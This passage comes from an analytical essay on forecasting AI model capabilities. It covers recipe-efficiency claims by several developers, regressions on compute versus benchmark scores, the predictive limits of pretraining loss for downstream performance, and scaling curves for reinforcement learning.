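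Somewhat larger runs suggest that data quality has a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their new dataset. The choice of benchmarks may also have favored the newer data. Developers of recent collections pick documents they predict will improve model performance, and if they measure performance with multiple-choice questions similar to those in the benchmarks, the benchmark results will exaggerate the general gain.

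The factor of 3.7 for models probably also understates how much model research has helped large runs. Patel and Han argue that much of this research made large amounts of compute usable by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit, because the old recipes still work at that scale.

### The "secret sauce" study

All of these experiments use public recipes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead looked for private advantages in the scores of released models. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, left out reasoning models, and fitted this regression to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects:

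ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + company + residual

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures any lasting advantage one developer has, and the residual captures whatever is specific to one model. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

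Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising ten to that power gives a compute-efficiency multiplier. The period term for the latest models is 0.692, so shared progress let developers reach the same score with 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times less compute than at the start.

The best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. It comes from breaking down the scores of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Between the two models, the left side of the equation rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while GPT-4.5's residual lowered it by 1.3. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation.

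OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

They repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from that website, and compute remained the largest contributor. The top model then becomes DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND with all 671 billion of its parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, and compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 if β stays the same. The published breakdown for this version also has an error. Its four parts add up to 1.2, but the stated total is 2.5, and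 the two scores imply 1.8.

The estimates are also least precise for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's company term is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692. The central estimate is that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4 to nearly 80 times. In a separate regression on large models from major developers, β is only 0.467. This may be partly due to errors in the compute figures, since noise in an input tends to flatten the estimated slope. OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta in the pooled regression and about 30 times as efficient in the large-model regression.

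The form of the equation is an even greater limitation for the second premise. Each company's term multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so Mertens and colleagues assume that a company's advantage is constant. They checked whether β changed over time and found no statistically significant shift, but they had too few models to estimate a separate slope for each company. If OpenAI's advantage grew with scale, the regression could attribute part of it to compute. The study is decent evidence that much larger training runs drove the frontier forward up to early 2025, but it doesn't show whether private and public recipes have the same exponent.

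### What developers claim about their own recipes

Three companies published multipliers for their recipes in 2026. All three figures are company claims.

| Company and recipe | Compared with | Claimed multiplier | How the company measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 | About 2.5 | "Overall scaling efficiency"; the announcement names no test or level of compute |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick | More than 10 | A scaling law fitted to small models, then the compute needed for a set level of performance |
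| Magic, current recipe | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 on code, 45 on research papers, 127 on mathematical reasoning | Loss on held-out text, with a curve fitted to Magic's own runs |

Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, credits the gain to a sparser mixture of experts, better training and data recipes, and two changes in how information moves through the network. One of those two changes, Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses earlier text into a memory of fixed size, has also been tested elsewhere. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes experiments with 5 to 15 billion parameters in which Kimi Delta Attention replaced a similar older method. Loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 points. So at least one part of Moonshot's recipe also works in another developer's, though this test doesn't confirm the overall figure of 2.5.

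Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains the method better but gives less detail about the recipe. Meta rebuilt its architecture, optimization and data over nine months, fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute needed to reach the same performance. It did not disclose the model's size, architecture or data, as *Life After Llama* notes. The fit used small models, so the tenfold difference in compute is an extrapolation if Meta applied it to the full-size model. That difference would also change with scale if the two recipes have different scaling exponents.

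Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with increasing compute, improves by about 63 percent a year measured against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary transformers. Meta compared Muse Spark with its own previous model, so that model's weaknesses contribute to the multiplier. Meta also says Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no number.

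Magic, a startup that builds coding models, makes the largest claim and gives the most detail. It says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports losses on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems, measured in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. Magic ran the open models itself and asked the hosting company Fireworks to check the results.

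The multiplier depends heavily on the text. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 120 on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately weights its training data toward software and AI research and away from subjects such as local news, so part of its advantage comes from specialization. A general-purpose developer couldn't adopt the same mix without making its models worse at something else.

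Magic's last step up in scale also brought a much smaller gain than the earlier ones. On private code, its four runs, labeled e21 to e24, scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, so the gains were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. The last gain was also less than half the one before it on research papers and mathematics. If the labels mean tenfold steps in compute, each gain should be the same fraction of the previous one under a scaling law with a fixed exponent. So either the last step was much smaller than tenfold or the largest run fell short of the earlier trend. This might make a projection to 10²⁶ FLOP unreliable, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because Magic's third run already came close to that model.

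Magic reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It also describes its progress as the gains from tens of separate changes multiplied together, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that combining changes gave much less than the product of their individual gains. Both can be true if Magic measured each change's gain with the earlier changes already in place.

Magic also estimates that Kimi K3 and Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Moonshot's and Meta's recipes would then differ by a factor of about 1.3, which would suggest that large developers' recipes are fairly similar. But Magic estimates that its own recipe is 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, or roughly 9 to 23 times as efficient as the two newer models' recipes. If that is right, a small company can build a very large private advantage, and outsiders couldn't know whether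 OpenAI or Anthropic has one too.

Gains of this size are more consistent with the finding of Mertens and colleagues than they seem. In their data, the compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. A tenfold better recipe would add one more order of magnitude, so compute would still account for 3.7 of the 4.7 total, or 79 percent. A better recipe matters more over a single year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute of notable models, and at that rate a tenfold better recipe is equivalent to about 20 months of compute growth.

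A forecaster who predicted Muse Spark's performance from a curve fitted to Llama 4 Maverick's recipe would have missed Meta's factor-of-ten improvement. If that factor applies to loss, the C4 exponent implies that the predicted reducible loss would be about 50 percent too high, even if the forecaster had the right exponent and compute.

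## From pretraining loss to what a model can do

A forecaster with the right curve, recipe and compute would know the next model's loss but would still have to work out what the model can do. The third premise of a public forecast is that loss predicts capability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies that support this premise by showing that models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar test scores, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. But it also finds that scores on most individual tests don't follow a simple curve.

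### Predicting a score in two steps

Researchers call a model's scores on tests and tasks its downstream performance. Scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because a small model and one ten times larger may both do no better than guessing, which leaves no trend to extend. Two-step prediction avoids this problem by first predicting the task loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. Task loss can fall while the score is still flat. The second step converts task loss into accuracy.

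Meta's researchers used this approach to predict Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* extended it to eight tests. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used its ladder of 16 small models to predict the scores of the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Ai2's method also works for models trained on much more text than the best split between parameters and tokens calls for, which Meta's method didn't cover.

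For the first step, Ai2 used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for L(N,D), with separate constants for each test. L here is the task loss, in bits per byte of the correct answer. The second step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constant b is the accuracy of a model that only guesses, and a + b is the highest accuracy the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

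In a made-up test with four choices per question, let b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 1 and k = −5. As the task loss falls from 1.4 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2, accuracy rises from 34 percent to 45, 63, 80 and 91 percent. Errors in the first step matter most where the curve is steep. A 5 percent error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 5 points at a task loss of 1.0, but by only about a third of a point at 0.4, near the top of the curve.

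Ai2 fitted the first curve to 16 losses per test, one from each fully trained small model. It fitted the second to about 1,400 measurements, because it also included partly trained models. It added an artificial point at 100 percent accuracy and zero loss, because the small models had not yet started to do well on some tests. For those tests, the top of the curve depends more on this assumption than on data. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Ai2 was extrapolating to about 80 and 200 times as much compute.

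| Test | 7B model, predicted | 7B model, actual | 13B model, predicted | 13B model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
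| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The predictions for the first four tests were within about 2 points, while the average error for the other four was 6.9 points. Scores on these four tend to vary more from one checkpoint to the next, so part of the error may be noise in the scores being predicted. Ai2 had already excluded two more tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. Predictions for all ten tests would probably have been less accurate overall.

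Even perfect loss forecasts would have removed less than half of the error. Across all eight tests, the two-step forecast of the 7B model's accuracy was off by an average of 5.9 percent of the actual value. When the researchers put the model's actual task loss into the sigmoid, the average error was still 3.7 percent. For the 13B model, the errors were 6.1 and 3.5 percent.

The ladder also predicted scores on an easier version of each test than the familiar format, in which the model sees all the options and has to name the right letter. In the easier version, the researchers calculated the model's loss on each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. According to Ai2, models can't handle the familiar format until they have several billion parameters, and the largest model in the ladder had 1.3 billion. The small models therefore couldn't have shown when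 a larger one would start to pass the test in that format.

### Why a lower loss can come with a worse score

Task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model has a loss of 0.9 bits per byte on the correct answer and 1.0 on the most probable wrong answer, so it gets the question right. A larger model predicts all plausible English better, so the two losses fall to 0.8 and 0.75. The task loss has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong because the wrong answer has the lower loss.

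A loss that includes the wrong answers should help with this, and Ai2 found that it did for some tests. But for MMLU and HellaSwag, the tests that mattered most to the researchers, the plain task loss worked better than both that loss and a general language-modeling loss. What OpenAI and Anthropic have published is closer to the general loss, so a forecaster who has only that lacks the more useful number for these tests.

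Another problem is that strict scoring makes steady improvement in individual steps look like a sudden jump in the final score. If a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent per step, 60 percent of the time. Lourie and Hu's paper cites 2023 work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that changing the performance measure can sometimes smooth out such jumps. It also cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

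### How many tests follow a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had given to their small models, checking whether each score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 (39 percent) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

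Some of the other 61 percent of tests may still be predictable. A sigmoid like Ai2's could describe some of the tests with a sudden jump, although it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part. Others may show no trend only because the models were too similar. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one research group's data but did in another's, whose models covered a wider range of losses.

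The choice of text for measuring loss is a more serious problem for anyone reading a published loss curve. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public text collection. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to perform much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better. Likewise, if OpenAI changed its training data, the drop in its loss on code could overstate the gain on one test and understate it on another.

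Small differences in how researchers set up a test can also matter. Ten tests appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' data and a later project's, and three of them showed different trends in the two datasets, even though both projects measured loss on C4. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things.

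Lourie and colleagues say their result applies to current practice and think better methods may overcome some of these problems. Lourie and Cho later showed that poor tuning alone can hide a scaling law for loss in small models. Poor tuning may also hide some trends in test scores.

### Learning the relationship from past runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) respond to this with NeuNeu, a small neural network that learns from earlier training runs how scores tend to develop, without assuming any particular curve. They argue that an average loss discards useful information, since two models with the same average can predict different tokens poorly. They also doubt that any simple formula can describe all tests, because scores improve on some, level off on others and get worse on the rest.

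NeuNeu predicts a model's later test score, with a range around it, from the model's scores so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. The researchers trained it on 144 public runs, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections, with 66 tests each. They gave it the first 20 percent of each new run and had it predict the rest.

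NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Sigmoids that convert average loss into accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true loss at the point they were predicting. NeuNeu's prediction ranges were also close to accurate, and the one meant to contain 80 percent of results contained 77.6 percent. It correctly ranked training setups by their final performance 76.6 percent of the time.

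Most of the improvement, though, comes from using observed benchmark scores. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of NeuNeu that received no information about loss. On MMLU, its average error was 2.11 points, compared with 2.02 for the full NeuNeu and 3.57 for the sigmoid. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.92, 0.51 and 4.01, respectively. On eight of the ten main tests, giving the network the average token probability instead of the individual ones made its predictions worse than giving it no loss information. Individual token losses contain useful information, but these results are weak support for the idea that a single average loss predicts capability.

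An outsider can't apply the method to an unreleased frontier model either, because it requires scores from the first fifth of that model's training. It then extrapolates by a factor of five in compute, much less than the Ai2 ladder had to. But a developer could make good use of it, and so could an outside reviewer with access to the model's checkpoints.

The sigmoids' accuracy on models they weren't fitted to may matter more to outsiders. Hu and colleagues tested them on Pythia, a family of open models, and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines a transformer with an older kind of network. Even with the loss known exactly, the errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the models used for fitting. A forecaster who fits a loss-to-accuracy curve to public models and applies it to a private one should expect similar trouble, because the private model also has a different recipe.

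### Frontier models with equal losses

The models discussed so far had all been through pretraining only, or nearly so. For finished models, the best evidence is the figures Kaplan published with Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026. 机器之心 reports these figures along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's own scores for the same models provide a check.

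| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI and 18 points higher on ECI. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, an 18-point gap corresponds to the difference between expected scores of about 3 percent and about 58 percent. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores lower on both indices. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for the two models are well apart, at 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

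According to Techkoll, Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) greatly increased capability but hardly changed the loss. He concludes that a safety limit barring developers from going below a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly could still have missed o3's score by 18 points.

Loss predicts capabilities better among models that are closer together in time. The next table lists seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased.

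| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In a linear fit to these points, the AECI score rises by about 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss, and the correlation is −0.95. Post-training also improved over the same months, and seven models are too few to separate the two effects, so the correlation is weaker support for the third premise than it looks. In a rough check using two models from August, the internal model's loss was 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's, but its score was only 1.2 points higher. The internal model may have had less post-training than a finished product, in which case the comparison understates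 the effect of lower loss.

These cases suggest treating loss as a rough lower bound on capability. A base model with a loss of 0.904 could support a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's later post-training got much more capability out of base models with that loss. A high loss is much weaker evidence of low capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss but could have any level of capability. Kaplan lists more realistic ways to raise the loss without hurting the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining.

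Even the lower bound can fail. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. The bound holds only if the new model has a data mix similar to its predecessor's and post-training that is at least as good.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov, a researcher at the group Aether, measured how quickly capability rises when loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models whose base models are also public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted:

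ECI = β₀ + β₁ × loss + β₂ × release date

The coefficient β₂ is the gain per year at a fixed pretraining loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 ECI points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points per year over the same period. The ratio is 52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

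The fit is good, with an R² of 0.90, and the result didn't depend much on whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material. This partly answers the worry that loss on code is misleading because newer models train on more code. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text could reverse a comparison, but they looked at individual tests and much smaller models. ECI averages over many benchmarks, and Ivanov's models differ so much in size that a moderate distortion from the choice of text would hardly change their order.

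The release date is a proxy for every improvement other than lower loss. These improvements include better RL and longer reasoning, and possibly training aimed at the benchmarks or copying the outputs of stronger models. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models, especially if developers put more effort into post-training because of a limit on loss.

OpenAI's record supports that doubt. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, ECI rose by 18 points at nearly constant loss, or about 20 points per year. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose at about 17 points per year. Both rates are well over twice Ivanov's 6.9, probably because both periods include the switch to reasoning models. All 19 of his models could already reason, so his regression doesn't capture that switch.

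A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would therefore still have to choose a rate for everything else. Choosing 20 points instead of 7 raises the forecast by 13 points, about as much as the open-weight frontier gains in a year. Another change as large as the arrival of reasoning models would make 7 points far too low, and forecasters could not predict that change from a loss curve.

### Why the indices show no break

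ECI and METR's own index did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, as they should have if loss largely determined capability. Any change in Epoch AI's scores was small. OpenAI's models gained about 11 points per year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, while the loss stayed almost flat. They gained 13 or 14 points per year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, while the loss was falling.

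METR's hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens rests on the design of the two indices. Techkoll explains that both let a model write as much as it likes before answering, so either a better base model or better use of tokens can raise its score. If OpenAI relied mainly on better reasoning until late 2025 and then on better base models, its scores would rise at a fairly steady rate while the loss curve bent sharply.

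OpenAI's own finding that its models could do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought as loss fell fits this, and Kaplan acknowledges the result in 机器之心's account. Loss may therefore be a good guide to what a model can do in a single step but a poor guide to what it can do with an hour to think. Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by giving all of OpenAI's models the same small limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should start improving faster in early 2026.

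Measurement error could also partly explain why no break appears in the trend. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 3.2 points wide for o3 but 5.7 points wide for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over seven months, a 2-point error in the last score changes the annual rate by more than 3 points, which is enough to hide a modest acceleration but not a sevenfold one.

Industry-wide indices can also hide differences between companies. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series, nostalgebraist argues that the well-known acceleration of ECI in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that RL for reasoning caused this speedup and that its benefit arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster at around that time or soon after, so better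 base models are a competing explanation, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

### Average scores and particular abilities

The Ai2 ladder was much better at predicting averages than individual results. It predicted that the 13B model would beat the 7B model by an average of 1.5 points across the eight tests, and the actual difference was almost exactly that. For ARC-Easy, it predicted a gain of 0.6 points, but the actual gain was 2.6. For OpenBookQA, it predicted a small gain, but the larger model did slightly worse. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, which is also one reason ECI has risen so steadily.

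People who prepare for dangerous or valuable abilities need the individual results. A government can't use an average over dozens of benchmarks to predict when a model will be able to break into a power company's network. Pachocki argues, in 机器之心's summary, that loss has an advantage over existing tests because it can give early warning of abilities that nobody has measured yet. That is reasonable as long as the warning is general. A sharp drop in loss is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but testers can't tell from it what to look for.

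OpenAI's results in mathematics show the limits of such a warning. As Yudkowsky complained, nobody had predicted what would happen at a loss of about 0.76. Even now that the threshold is known, it may not apply to another company. A rival with an equally good base model might prove nothing important if its RL is weaker, while one with stronger RL might prove an important result sooner, even from a worse base model.

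Abilities that no smaller model has shown are the hardest to forecast. Suppose a model fails a task in all 100 attempts. Its true success rate could be one in a million, but it could also be 1 percent, since a model with that rate would still fail 100 times in a row 37 percent of the time. Under OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding scores, with an assumed exponent of 0.17, a model at 1 percent would need about 70,000 times more compute to reach 50 percent, and a model at one in a million would need about 40 million times more. Running many more attempts or giving partial credit for intermediate steps would narrow the range, but only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

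## Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is far more capable, mainly because of reinforcement learning (RL). A forecast of a finished model therefore needs an estimate of what RL will add, and the fourth premise is that forecasters can make one. They have much less evidence for this than for pretraining. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel told Anthropic's chief executive that pretraining had well-known public trends, but RL had "no publicly known scaling law". Researchers had proposed one four months earlier, but it describes only a single training run on a fixed set of problems, and forecasters need much more than that.

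### Why RL has no equivalent of pretraining loss

In RL on mathematics or code, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training procedure compares each reward with the average across the answers. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer's reward is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

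The gain from RL depends on the starting model. A strong model may learn a lot from problems that are too hard for a weak model to learn anything from. The gain also depends on the problems and on how the checker assigns rewards, so a 60 percent pass rate in one company's training run isn't comparable to a 60 percent pass rate in another's.

The reward can be a poor measure of progress even within one run. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind point out that pretraining loss has a clear meaning in information theory, while people design rewards ad hoc. They trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because rewards don't track learning continuously. The team therefore used Elo ratings, as in chess. Every pair of trained agents played the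 same set of levels, and the agent with the higher score on a level won that level.

Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held for up to 100 times more compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with ten times the compute would win about 80 percent of levels. But Elo ratings only rank agents against one another and don't measure what any of them can do. In Craftax, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute, which Zheng and colleagues connect to the known tendency of RL agents to learn one thing at a time. For this reason, they argue against expecting a scaling law for every RL environment.

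A further complication with language models is that RL on one subject can help or hurt performance in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

The same RL run can appear to help or hurt, depending on the test and, even on a single test, on the number of attempts per problem. In mathematics, the RL-trained models usually did better than the originals with one attempt but solved fewer problems with 1,024. RL had made Qwen concentrate on fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question instead of 3.24, which helps when the favored strategy works and hurts when only a rare one does. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model could hardly do, RL raised the success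 rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

### Predicting the second half of a run from the first

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make RL as predictable as pretraining. The researchers, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, a very large budget for published research. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

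R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, so a lower value means faster progress. B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10 percent of the total gain to 90 percent takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times if B is 1 and 9 times if B is 2.

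The researchers tested many design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. In their largest run, they trained this model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the run's results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because the fits were more stable without them. The second half of the run closely followed the prediction. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

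These extrapolation factors are only 2 and 2.8, while OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A pretraining ladder predicts a large model's performance before anyone trains it, whereas ScaleRL's curve needs data from the first half of the run it predicts. A developer can use the curve to judge whether a run is worth continuing, but an outsider who can't see the first half can't fit the curve.

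Predicting the second half can also be easy. The curve is almost flat near the ceiling, so a forecaster who assumed no further progress might be off by only 2 or 3 points. The comparisons between recipes are a better test because they include runs that were still improving.

The validation problems also make prediction easier. Khatri and colleagues trained on Polaris-53K, a collection of mathematics problems, and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems set aside from it at random. The model had not seen these problems, but they were similar in kind and difficulty to its training problems. More compute meant more passes through the same collection. The researchers defend this choice by pointing out that pretraining studies also measure loss on text similar to the training data, and it is a sensible way to compare training methods.

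The validation score doesn't show how far the gains carry over to other tasks, which is the hardest part to forecast. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, rose steadily along with the validation score. But in training runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising, so a forecast based only on the validation score would have overestimated the gains on those benchmarks.

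### Which choices raise the ceiling

The formula separates recipe improvements that raise the ceiling A from those that reduce the compute needed to reach it.

| Design choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Higher ceiling, 0.61 instead of 0.52 |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
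| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger base model | Higher ceiling |
| Generating answers and updating the model continuously, without waiting | Better efficiency |
| How to average the loss, how to normalize rewards and which problems to repeat | Mostly better efficiency |

The loss function is the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates. If a token's probability has changed a lot since the model wrote the answer, DAPO can drop that token from the update, whereas CISPO keeps it with a capped weight. The precision fix deals with a similar problem, which arises because one set of chips generates the answers and another updates the model. Small rounding differences lead the two sets to compute different probabilities for the same token, and computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers reduces this mismatch. Three repeated runs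 of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so an increase of 0.09 is far larger than chance would explain.

Larger batches and longer answers look worse at first than smaller batches and shorter answers, and overtake them only later, so a lab with a small budget that stopped its tests early would choose the wrong setting. Fitting the curve can reveal the higher ceiling before the crossover, which is the method's most useful feature.

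However, these effects don't simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, even for the loss function and the precision fix. The reversals mostly affected efficiency. With DAPO's loss, for example, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77, so going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain requires multiplying compute by about 12 instead of 9. The precision fix mattered again on the larger Scout model. A forecaster who learns that a company has adopted one of these techniques therefore can't tell whether to expect a higher ceiling, faster progress toward it or almost no change.

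The effect of the base model matters most for forecasting. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. The formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so one generation's ceiling can't be used for the next if the base model has improved. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that links RL to pretraining compute, model size and RL data. Cheng and colleagues cite first attempts at such links by Tan and colleagues, for mathematical reasoning, and by Shen and colleagues.

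### Two laws that fit the same results

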